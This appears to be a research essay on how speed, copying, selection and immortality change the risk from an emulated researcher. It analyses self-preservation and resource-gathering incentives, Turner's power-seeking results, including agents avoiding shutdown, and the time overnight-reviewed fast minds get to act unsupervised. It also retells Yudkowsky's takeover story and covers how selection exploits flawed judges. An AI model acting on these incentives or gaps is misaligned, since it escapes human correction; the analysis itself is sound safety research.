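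This seems right about supplies and ageing but less so about criticism. If a colleague takes a week to read the chemist's draft, his comments reach her after 19 subjective years. The internet gives her plenty to read but hardly anyone to talk to at her own pace. Gwern notes that people are worse at finding flaws in their own ideas than in other people's, and that researchers without outside contact easily waste a month or a year on a mistake. The chemist could waste a career on one before anyone corrected her. She may also become very sure of herself after 19 years without objections, so speed could affect her judgement even if her values were unchanged at the start.

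### Whether thought can replace experiments

How much the chemist gains from speed depends on how many of her experiments she can replace by thinking harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the classic case that she could replace a very large number. In the story, humans have an average IQ of 140. The stars start to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture, and ten years later a second picture arrives. Physicists study each picture for a decade, and after only a few pictures they have inferred most of the physics of the place they come from. They conclude that their universe is a simulation run by aliens who are slow and not very bright. Eventually the humans persuade the aliens to give them internet access, work out the aliens' equivalent of protein folding, and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients for tiny self-assembling machines. The takeover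 lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He grants that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but thinks people wrongly assume that this limit must be close to what humans manage.

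*Thinkism* (2008), an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on his blog The Technium, takes nearly the opposite position. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argues that nobody can find out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster mind doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster than the cell, but someone still has to check them against real cells. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he objects to the idea that it would produce a great many discoveries within days.

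A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to the falling-apple claim in 2023. A few frames rule out a great many possible worlds, but the gains shrink quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing. The frames also lack the crucial evidence that objects attract each other. The force between two apples half a metre apart is only a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure gravity between objects on Earth, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Someone who has only seen apples fall could equally conclude that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. titotal accepts that an AI could have worked out the known laws of physics far faster than humans did from the same experiments, but thinks it would still have needed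 those experiments.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. Yudkowsky claims that the superintelligence would have general relativity on its list of candidate theories, while titotal mostly argues that it couldn't tell whether the theory was true. Thought is good at producing candidates, which are sometimes what a science lacks. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory before Einstein explained why. In other cases the science lacks a measurement, and a thousand years of thought may only produce more candidates.

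For the chemist, Kelly's account is the better guide. The people in Yudkowsky's story are a whole civilization, cleverer than ours and running about sixty billion times faster than the aliens, and even they have to use the aliens' laboratories before they can build anything. The chemist is one competent person running a thousand times faster than normal. But Kelly's argument is weaker if thinking can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose the chemist does ninety years of thinking instead of nine, and plans so well that she needs only a fifth of her original year of waiting. The thinking takes 33 days at her new speed and the waiting takes 73, so she finishes her ten-year project in under four months. That is about 34 times as fast as she would have finished at normal speed, compared with 9.9 times when she needed every experiment.

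The decent people in the story turn against the aliens because they discover that these powerful and foolish beings could switch off their universe, perhaps by accident. Most people would want to do something about that. The characters' speed makes them almost impossible to stop, but it doesn't give them the motive. The chemist has no such motive as long as her funder treats her well, though an emulation running on someone else's computer might come to see her position as similar to theirs.

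### Supervising her

At a thousand times normal speed, ordinary delays become very long for the chemist. Her supervisors have the opposite problem, because she gets through years of work before they can respond.

| What she is waiting for | Calendar time | Her subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| A web page to load | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| A reply to an email | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| A safety review | 1 day | 2.7 years |
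| An experiment | 30 days | 82 years |
| Approval by an ethics committee | 50 to 138 days | 137 to 378 years |

The last row uses the range of average approval times from *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), which lists approval procedures among the things that may not keep up with faster research.

How much control the supervisors lose depends on whether they check her work before or after she acts on it. Suppose they read her logs each morning and stop her if something looks wrong. If they leave at six in the evening and return at nine, she has had 1.7 years to herself, which is long enough to complete a bad plan. If instead she needs approval to order chemicals, operate equipment or send out code, she is no freer to act than she was at normal speed. The reviewers may still struggle to understand what they are approving, since a plan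 can now have years of reasoning behind it.

Checking her work before she continues slows her down a lot. Suppose her supervisors review her after every month of her own work, as a careful manager might with a new employee. She finishes a month's work in 44 minutes. If she then stops for a one-day review, she gets through her work only about thirty times as fast as an ordinary researcher, because the review has become the slow part in Amdahl's formula. With one-hour reviews, the figure is about 420. Day-long reviews remove 97 percent of her speed, so supervisors will be tempted to review her less often. At Amodei's lower figure of ten times human speed, a one-day review takes ten subjective days, a delay that many researchers already put up with.

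Nobody has lived through anything like this waiting, so we can only guess how the chemist would react to it. She might become reckless. At normal speed, she willingly follows a rule that delays her by a day, but when sped up, she experiences each such delay as 2.7 years. She could start breaking rules without any change in her values, because obeying them has become so much more unpleasant, just as the same person might queue for ten minutes but not for a week.

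She could also become more patient. Outside her computer, a 30-day experiment still delays cheaper ammonia by only 30 days. If she wants the catalyst for the sake of the people who will use it, she has no more reason to hurry than before, and she has plenty of other projects to work on. She might also spend the wait paused. Gwern points out that an emulation can slow itself down, and if someone pauses her until the result arrives, she experiences no delay. The pressure towards recklessness therefore depends mostly on who controls her speed and whether they insist on keeping her busy.

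If she does stay awake for the whole experiment, she will have lived another 82 years between designing it and getting the result. By then she may no longer remember why she wanted the result, or may want something else. Such value drift would be a real change in character, and speed would have contributed to it by fitting a lifetime into a month. But it is only a guess that her values would drift, and the drift could make her milder as easily as more extreme.

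### The same small risk, taken more often

Even if none of this happens and the chemist's character stays exactly as it was, speed can still raise the danger per calendar year. Every researcher has some small chance of making a terrible mistake, such as releasing a pathogen or starting a process that nobody can stop. The expected number of catastrophes in a calendar year is

number of researchers × speed-up factor × risk per researcher-year

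where a researcher-year is one subjective year of one person's work. Suppose the risk is one in a billion per researcher-year. Nobody has measured it, and the figure is only there to make the arithmetic concrete.

Applying the formula to today's world requires a count of researchers. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), from the UN Statistics Division, gives UNESCO's latest figure of 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, counting part-timers as fractions. UN Geneva's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) puts the world population at nearly 8.2 billion in mid-2024, so there are about 12 million researchers. Science|Business reported UNESCO's older count of 8.8 million for 2018, and the number has been growing by 4.4 percent a year.

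The table compares them with the chemist alone and with 50 million researchers working at ten times human speed. This population is the same size as Amodei's, but its members are ordinary researchers with ordinary caution. If catastrophes occur independently and the expected number in a period is λ, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ).

| Who is working | Researcher-years per calendar year | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
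|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chemist at 1,000 times speed | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| The world's 12 million researchers | 12 million | 0.012 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 50 million researchers at 10 times speed | 500 million | 0.5 | 39% | 99% |

The chemist alone adds as much risk as a thousand ordinary colleagues, which is very little compared with the 12 million who already exist. A speed-up matters much more when it applies to a large population. The 50 million fast researchers produce about 42 times as many expected catastrophes per year as today's workforce, although each of them is as careful as a researcher is now. The factor of 42 doesn't depend on the invented risk figure. If the true risk is a thousand times smaller, both yearly numbers are too, and the fast researchers' number may be acceptably low.

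The calculation assumes that risk grows with thinking time. If a catastrophe requires laboratory work, time spent waiting limits the risk too. When waiting takes up a tenth of each project and every researcher does one project at a time, a ten-fold speed-up of thought makes projects only 5.3 times faster, and the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 23 percent instead of 39. The calculation can also understate the risk. Today's risk per researcher-year is as low as it is partly because colleagues and safety officers catch mistakes. If they can't keep up with faster researchers, the risk per researcher-year rises, even though the researchers are no more careless.

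One reply is that faster research also produces safeguards sooner, such as vaccines, better containment and methods for catching errors. Suppose a safeguard that removes the danger completely takes 120 million researcher-years to develop. Today's workforce would need ten years, and the fast population about three months. The expected number of catastrophes before the safeguard is finished is 0.12 in both cases, because both groups do the same amount of risky work. On this view, the higher yearly figure is misleading, because the dangerous period is shorter by the same factor. If there are also dangers that research doesn't cause, such as natural pandemics, the faster population is safer overall, because it is exposed to them for less time before it has a defence.

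The reply depends on safeguards speeding up as much as the risky work does. Many safeguards need clinical trials, inspections, laws or new equipment in thousands of laboratories, and these take calendar time. Suppose the world needs one more year after the research is done to put the safeguard into use, and other research continues during that year. With today's workforce, the expected number of catastrophes before everyone is protected is then 0.13, hardly more than without the extra year. With the fast population it is 0.62, because that population does 500 million researcher-years of other work during the year. The fast population could avoid most of this risk by slowing down until the safeguard is in place, which emulations can do easily if whoever sets their speed agrees.

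## Running many copies and choosing among their results

Whoever runs a million copies of the chemist can use them in three ways. The copies can divide a job among themselves, so that one writes code while another reads papers. They can all do the same job and pool their answers. Or they can all do the same job while someone scores the results and keeps only the best one.

Dividing a job among copies of a chemist mainly gets it done sooner. The result is roughly what one chemist would have produced in a much longer time, and it has not been selected from many alternatives. If the job is itself a search, such as testing a million compounds, the copies do select among the compounds, but no more strongly than one chemist would if she tested them all herself.

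Pooling the copies' results makes an answer more accurate without pushing it in any particular direction. Suppose a thousand copies each measure the catalyst's yield on separate equipment, and each measurement has a random error of about one percentage point. Their average will typically be off by 0.03 points, and it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the chemist's manager reports only the highest of the thousand readings, his figure will be about 3.2 points too high. The copies did the same work in both cases, so the optimization pressure toward high readings came only from the manager's decision to report the highest one.

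A group of mild researchers can amount to a strong optimizer. Someone who takes the highest-scoring of their million sensible plans has searched much harder than any one researcher did, whereas picking a plan at random would give an ordinary one.

### How selection changes the odds

Suppose N copies each write a draft independently and no two drafts get the same score. Let u be a draft's rank, meaning the share of all the drafts she might write that would score lower. An ordinary draft is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of N has a rank below u only if all N drafts do, which has probability uᴺ. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density:

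f(u) = N u^(N−1)

An ordinary draft's density is 1 everywhere, so f(u) is the factor by which selection multiplies the likelihood of a draft of rank u. At the top rank, u = 1, the factor is N, which gives the log₂ N bits, about 20 for a million copies. Slightly lower ranks gain less, and a draft of middle rank almost never wins.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the possible winners gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

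D = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln(N u^(N−1)) du = ln N + (N−1) ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) ln u du

The last integral equals −1/N, so

D = ln N − (N−1)/N

D is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a million copies, D is 13.8 − 1.0 = 12.8 nats, or 18.5 bits. This is a little less than 20 bits because the winner isn't always at the top of the range.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can greatly overstate the true divergence. If the chemist could write only two different drafts, each equally likely, then taking the better one would apply at most one bit of selection, however many copies she had. Faithful emulations that receive the same inputs, with no random noise, all write the same draft, so the manager would gain nothing by choosing among a million of them. He would first have to let the copies become different,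 perhaps by giving each one different notes.

To find out how good the winner is, we also need to know how scores vary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a standard approximation for the typical size of the largest of m draws from a normal distribution. With an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it is

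b(m) = √(2 ln m) − (ln ln m + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln m))

For a million draws this gives 5.26 − 0.49 = 4.77 standard deviations. The average winner is slightly higher, at about 4.9, because the best draft is occasionally exceptional.

### How much harm selection can add

A particular draft can win only if at least one copy writes it. The chance of that is at most N times the chance that a single copy writes it, so

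P(the winner is draft d) ≤ N × P(one copy writes draft d)

If harm is never negative, we can multiply both sides by the harm each draft would do and add up over all drafts. This shows that the winner's expected harm is at most N times that of an ordinary draft.

Jessica Taylor proved the corresponding result for her quantilizer in "Quantilizers" (2016). Each option in the top fraction q becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest are ruled out, so expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, choosing from the top 10 percent causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the ordinary source, and choosing from the top 1 percent at most 100 times. Choosing the best of a million drafts has the same limit as a quantilizer with q set to one in a million. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers*,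 an introductory post, recommends best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good.

| Copies | Pressure | Divergence from an ordinary draft | Winner's average score, in standard deviations | Limit on the growth of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.4 nats | 1.5 | 10-fold |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 5.9 nats | 3.2 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 million | 19.9 bits | 12.8 nats | 4.9 | 1 million-fold |
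| 1 billion | 29.9 bits | 19.7 nats | 6.1 | 1 billion-fold |

In the last two columns, going from a thousand copies to a million raises the winner's average score by half, but it raises the limit on expected harm a thousandfold. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about selecting among the outputs of a model that imitates a good person, argues that selection is about as dangerous as it is powerful. It adds that each additional bit of selection requires as many drafts as all the previous bits combined.

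The limit is only a ceiling, and how close the danger comes to it depends on the score. Suppose the copies write plans for starting up a pilot reactor, and one in ten million of the chemist's drafts leaves out the step that flushes air from the pipes before hydrogen enters. If she wrote one plan a week, she would make this mistake about once in 190,000 years. But a plan without the step is quicker and cheaper, so it gets a higher score, and the manager who judges the plans doesn't notice the omission. The chance that at least one of a million drafts contains the flaw is

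1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If the flawed draft is always chosen when there is one, a mistake she would practically never have made gets used in almost one project in ten. Over ten such projects, the chance that this happens at least once is 63 percent.

The result depends heavily on how the score treats the flaw. If leaving out the step doesn't affect the score, the winner is no more likely to have the flaw than any other draft, and the chance stays at one in ten million. If the omission adds only two standard deviations to the score, a flawed draft usually loses to higher-scoring ones, but the flaw is still more than 2,500 times as likely to end up in the chosen plan, at roughly one in four thousand. A manager who knew about the missing step could check for it, but he can't check for flaws that haven't occurred to him.

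The limit also weakens when someone selects repeatedly within one project. MIRI's summary mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlated choices can multiply into something worse. Suppose that at each of a project's ten stages, a hundred copies propose the next step and the manager keeps the best. Each choice makes a step at most a hundred times as likely, but a whole path of ten steps can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely, a limit so loose that it hardly rules anything out. The same multiplication applies when someone selects the winning researchers, rather than their plans, and copies them for the next round.

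Taylor's guarantee also depends on a condition that Carey (2019) makes precise in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. Carey divides what a designer wants into a part that the score measures and a part that it misses. The guarantee holds if the missed part can do unlimited harm but only limited good. If it can also do unlimited good, there is a guarantee only for using ordinary drafts without selecting among them. Ordinary drafts may be safe on average only because large unmeasured benefits in most of them make up for large unmeasured harms in a few, and selection could discard the benefits and keep the harms. For example, a careful chemist's plans probably contain many small precautions that no score counts.

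Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of humans doing them. In one, the aim was to make a hopping robot move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward. A system trained to maximize the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true goal in all three tasks. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1 percent of recordings also worked clearly better than imitating all of them. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all the recordings. So mild selection may be safer than maximizing but no better than imitating people without selection.

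### When the best score goes to a bad draft

The pilot-reactor case required a rare, unlucky flaw. More ordinary errors in a score can also spoil selection, depending on how those errors are distributed.

Start with a score that equals true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Then a draft with score s has an average quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

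If the two variances are equal, the winner's score is on average half quality and half luck. With a million drafts, the winner's score averages 6.9 and its true quality averages 3.4, on a scale where quality has a standard deviation of 1. The manager will be disappointed, but he still gets a much better draft than an ordinary one, and more copies would continue to help.

Suppose the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution allows. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the judge scores drafts perfectly except for one in ten thousand, which he overrates by a random amount larger than any difference in quality. With ten copies, such an error is very unlikely, and the winner's quality averages 1.5. With a thousand copies, it averages 2.9. But with ten thousand copies, the judge makes at least one huge error about 63 percent of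 the time, and the average falls to 1.4. With a million copies, there are about a hundred such errors and one of them always wins, so the winner is no better on average than a draft picked at random, and worse than the winner from ten copies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in AI systems. A reward model is a model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can predict which answer they would prefer. Developers often use one as the score. Since it would have cost too much to have people judge so many answers, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for them and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its judgements, used these to pick the best of n answers, and looked up how good the winners really were. True quality rose at first and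 later fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

which peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so selection could go further before it did harm. The setup leaves out one source of error, because the large model's own judgements may not match what people want.

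Recent work has made it clearer how far selection can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the judge has to know. In their model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given question. If selection moves the result K nats away from an ordinary answer, the average gain in quality is at most

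σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The second term in the braces shows that the judge's knowledge limits the gain no matter how many drafts there are. The paper recommends raising K in step with ln(pM). Since K is about ln N − 1 for best-of-N, the number of copies worth choosing among grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons the judge has learned from. A manager who has learned from a few thousand comparisons can make good use of thousands of copies, but not of a million.

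Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The best achievable gain rose with the square root of ln M, and this curve explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when the comparisons contained no errors. Real people's preferences might behave differently, since a model again stood in for them.

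Selection can backfire even without heavy tails. Yano and colleagues study problems with right and wrong answers, and treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let right answers have an average score μ_c with standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, then the wrong answers catch up at roughly

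n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For instance, if right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, then n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Beyond that, further drafts mostly add wrong answers with high scores. In a test of 2,878 problem-model pairs, with 10,000 answers each, right answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Yano and colleagues suggest estimating n* from the scores as they come in and stopping at that number.

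Other researchers change how the judge chooses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N suffers from this problem when N is large, and offers a more pessimistic rule that doesn't get worse as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose and then fell as N grew under standard best-of-N, but kept improving under its own cautious rule. It argues that an earlier remedy, keeping the chosen answers close to those the judge was trained on, also rejects answers that are unfamiliar because they are better. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which deals with training a model rather than selecting its answers, finds that penalizing the model for moving away from its starting behaviour doesn't reliably protect against heavy-tailed errors in the score, but that capping the score or otherwise ensuring its errors have a light tail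 does.

The chemist is in a fairly good position when the copies compete over catalysts, because anyone can make the winning catalyst and test it again, which would reveal a lucky reading. The manager has no such check when they compete over research plans, safety arguments or explanations. He is comparing a million documents by how convincing he finds them, and it would be enough to mislead him if a very small share were convincing for the wrong reasons.

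### A million drafts by the same person

So far the drafts have been independent, like drafts by a million different people. Copies of the chemist have had the same training and the same habits, and they have the same favourite methods. Suppose we compare her with chemists in general, and that drafts by two of her copies have scores with a correlation of ρ. We can write each score, in standard deviations, as

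score = √ρ × (what all her copies share) + √(1−ρ) × (what differs from copy to copy)

Choosing the best draft by a chemist's copies can't improve what all the drafts share, so the gain comes only from their differences. If ρ is the correlation between the drafts' quality, the best of a million drafts beats her average draft by √(1−ρ) × 4.9 standard deviations. When ρ is 0.9, this is about 1.5, the same margin by which the best of ten drafts by ten unrelated chemists beats the average chemist's draft. Nobody has measured ρ for copies of a person, and 0.9 is only an example, but a million copies add surprisingly little when the correlation is high. A thousand different chemists would search much more widely, and their best draft would beat the average chemist's by 3.2 standard deviations.

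The narrower search doesn't make the rare flaw any rarer. Selection can make a flaw up to a million times more likely in the winning plan than in the chemist's ordinary drafts, however much those drafts resemble what other people would write. If one in ten million of her plans leaves out the flushing step, independently from copy to copy, selection can still raise the chance to nearly 10 percent. She therefore gets less benefit from selection but can still face all of its danger. Using her copies is safer in one respect, because none of them, at least at the start, wants power or lacks concern for others. A million different people would include some who do, and a careless score could favour them.

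Correlated copies are also poor at checking each other. If a competent reviewer misses one mistake in ten, three reviewers who miss mistakes independently will all miss only one in a thousand. But if the chemist misses a mistake because of something she misunderstood as a student, every copy of her shares that misunderstanding. If all her misses were like this, a million copies would still miss one mistake in ten. Selection has the same problem when a copy is the judge, because the score won't reflect flaws she can't see.

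Today's AI models suggest how similar the outputs of copied minds might be. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, each with many possible good answers. They asked models some of these questions 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between about 0.7 and 0.8. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of the 1,250 metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver.

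These figures measure similarity in wording and meaning, so they can't be used in place of ρ. Two proofs may be identical except for the line that makes one of them wrong, and two very different essays may be equally good. But the study suggests that replacing copies of one model with several different models adds less variety than one might expect. It also found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers people disagreed about, which is where a manager would most want help.

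### Whether copies do better work or only more of it

A common objection to worrying about copies is that they increase the amount of work done but not its quality. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training a new model, not by running many copies of GPT-3, and hiring more people doesn't give a company the abilities of a genius. *When to use quantilization* partly agrees, saying that methods based on imitating human reasoning, including brain emulation, can basically produce only speed superintelligence, not quality superintelligence.

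This is true of an average draft, but selection makes a difference that the objection overlooks. Suppose one draft in 100,000 contains an idea that solves the problem. A single copy will almost certainly not have it. Among a million independent drafts there will be about ten, and the chance that there is at least one is

1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

If the manager can recognize the idea, he ends up with better work than the chemist would normally do in a lifetime. In mathematics he often can, because a computer can check a formal proof. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect judge, success improves much more slowly, if at all, as copies are added. So whether copying leads to better work depends largely on how easy good work is to recognize.

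The limit on harm also applies to brilliant work. If the chance that she writes some revolutionary theory is one in a trillion, a million copies can't raise it above one in a million. Choosing the best result gets us what she would produce on her best day, but not a theory she could never write. The objection is right about this, though the same limit also reassures us a little about schemes that would take a much cleverer mind to invent.

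Copies are a poor substitute for thinking time as well. *How large of an army could you make*, a post that estimates how many copies of the first human-level AI its training hardware could run, points out that a billion people with one second each couldn't solve a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while one person with a billion seconds, or about 31 years, should find it easy. Each step depends on the one before, so people can't work on all the steps at once. For a system built in 2050, the post estimates about a million copies running at a hundred times human speed, give or take several orders of magnitude. Those copies would have both numbers and thinking time, as the chemist's do.

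*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared a single AI agent with four ways of organizing several, across 180 combinations of model, organization and task. Each arrangement had the same tools and the same total budget of text to read and write. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task where every step depends on earlier ones, all the teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Agents that worked separately with nobody checking them amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under a coordinator. Adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45 percent of the task.

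Because the budget was fixed, the study shows how much is lost by dividing a given amount of thinking among several agents. A million copies of the chemist would do a million times as much thinking, so they could spend most of it on coordination and still get more done than one chemist. The experiment also used small teams of models from 2025, and better models may coordinate better. But its results are a reason to doubt that a large group of copies automatically acts like one very capable mind.

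For some purposes, though, more work is enough, even if no copy is cleverer than the original. If a skilled programmer can find one serious security flaw in widely used software every two months, many thousands of copies searching different programs could find thousands of flaws in that time, probably faster than anyone could repair them. The chemist's copies would presumably report what they found, but someone other than the chemist may decide which results to keep and what to do with them.

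## Removing fatigue and death

Endurance and an unlimited lifespan could each separately change what the chemist does, even if nobody copies her or chooses among her results. Endurance lets her do more work each day, and it affects her mildness if she used to stop because she was tired or bored. An unlimited lifespan gives her more days to work, which affects her mildness if a long future makes different plans worthwhile.

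Removing fatigue alone increases the amount of work a researcher can do by fairly little. If an ordinary researcher manages 50 good hours in a 168-hour week, one who never rests does about 3.4 times as much, which is small next to a thousandfold speed-up.

Fatigue also does little to restrain her. A night's sleep delays a tired chemist's bad plan but doesn't change what she wants. The interruption may do some good, because it gives her time to reconsider an idea she had at midnight and to see people who don't share her interest in catalysts. An untiring chemist could get the same benefit by taking breaks.

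Removing fatigue would also prevent the mistakes people make because they are tired. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary researcher is tired for a quarter of her working hours and is four times as likely to make a dangerous mistake in a tired hour as in a rested one. Her average risk per hour is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 times what it would be if she were always rested. Without fatigue, her risk per hour falls by 43 percent, but she works 3.4 times as many hours, so her risk per week still nearly doubles.

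In the ticket game, a player keeps buying random numbers until another one isn't worth buying. Tiredness is one reason to stop. If it were the only reason, a player who never tired would hold out for a perfect 1. But searching also takes time that even a tireless player could spend on something else. This matters less to someone who never dies, because she can spend this evening in the laboratory and go to the opera later. Removing both fatigue and death therefore weakens the reasons to stop more than removing either alone.

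Boredom differs from tiredness, since a well-rested person can be bored within minutes. It is often a rough signal that more of the same isn't worth doing. When the chemist averages repeated measurements, the random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so a fifth measurement reduces it by about 11 percent and a hundred-and-first by half a percent. She gets bored long before the hundredth and stops, even if she has never worked out why she should. Arbital's broomstick has no such signal. If the chemist couldn't be bored, she could still tell that she was learning little, because she knows the arithmetic and has agreed on a target, but a colleague who had relied on boredom to stop him might carry on.

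Boredom may not be a reliable safeguard. People get bored with repeated safety inspections as well as repeated measurements, and a bored researcher may drop a small problem for a more ambitious one.

### Plans that pay only in a long life

Suppose the chemist produces one unit of research a year. Alternatively, she could spend her first 30 years gathering means, such as money, equipment and influence, and then produce two units a year. Over a career of T years, her total output is

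working at once: T

gathering first: 2(T − 30)

Gathering first is better only if T is more than 60. In a 40-year career it gives her 20 units instead of 40, and in a 1,000-year career it gives her 1,940 instead of 1,000.

She might also be able to repeat this, doubling her output again with each further 30 years of gathering. After k rounds her total is 2ᵏ(T − 30k), and the last two columns of the table give the best k.

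| Career in years | Output if she works at once | Output if she gathers for 30 years first | Best number of 30-year rounds | Output with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 or 1 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 | 2 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,940 | 32 | 172 billion |

If the chemist has a thousand years, she does best to gather resources for the first 960 and do research for the last 40. These figures aren't realistic, since 32 doublings would multiply her output rate by 4.3 billion and she would exhaust the planet's resources first, but they show that a longer career favors more gathering. If her career has no end, the output gained from another round of gathering always eventually exceeds the output lost to the delay, so a chemist who tried to maximize her lifetime output would keep gathering and never start her research.

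A long life also makes small improvements worth a long wait. If 30 years of gathering multiply her yearly output by m, they increase her total output in any career longer than 30m/(m − 1) years. That threshold is 330 years for a 10 percent improvement and 3,030 years for a 1 percent improvement.

The scientist's values are the same in every row of the table. Money and influence become more attractive only because she has longer to use them. Both are typical instrumental goals, as is staying switched on. An immortal chemist who is switched off loses all the work she would ever have done, which is far more than the few years of work an ordinary chemist loses if she has to leave her post at sixty.

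All this assumes that she wants as much output as she can get. Suppose instead that she wants only X units, enough to finish her catalyst, and wants them soon. Starting work at once takes X years, while gathering means first takes 30 + X/2 years, which is quicker only if X is more than 60. A ten-year project would take 35 years if she gathered means first. She would start today however long she expected to live, so a long life doesn't make her gather means as long as her aim stays capped and modest.

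Impatience has a similar effect. If each year's delay makes output worth 3 percent less to her, gathering first is worth about 0.8 times as much as working at once (2 × 0.97³⁰), even if she lives forever. At 1 percent a year it is worth about 1.5 times as much, and the two plans are equal at roughly 2.3 percent. A yearly chance that her funder cancels the project discourages long schemes in the same way, though it also gives her a reason to make the project harder to cancel.

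Lifespan matters more at high speed. If the chemist ran a thousand times faster but still had only a forty-year career, she would retire after two weeks of calendar time, before a 30-day experiment finished. She could not carry out any slow scheme in the outside world. Much of what she might be tempted to do at that speed would be possible only if she also didn't die.

### Far-sighted agents and power

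The 30-year plan is one invented case, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove more general results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* about which actions are best for agents with many different goals. They use Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves among states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on its current state. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead. At γ = 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

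Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose between two places to stay for good has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3. With ten such places, the power is 10/11.

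The proofs use a symmetry. Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to shutdown, and the right path leads to any of nine other states where it can stay. If we assign ten different rewards to these ten final states in every possible order, the highest reward is on the right in nine out of ten cases, so an agent that cares only about the long run should go right in those cases. This holds for any ten different rewards. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. For most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's own scoring, the best long-run policy avoids being eaten immediately, because a dead player has only one state left.

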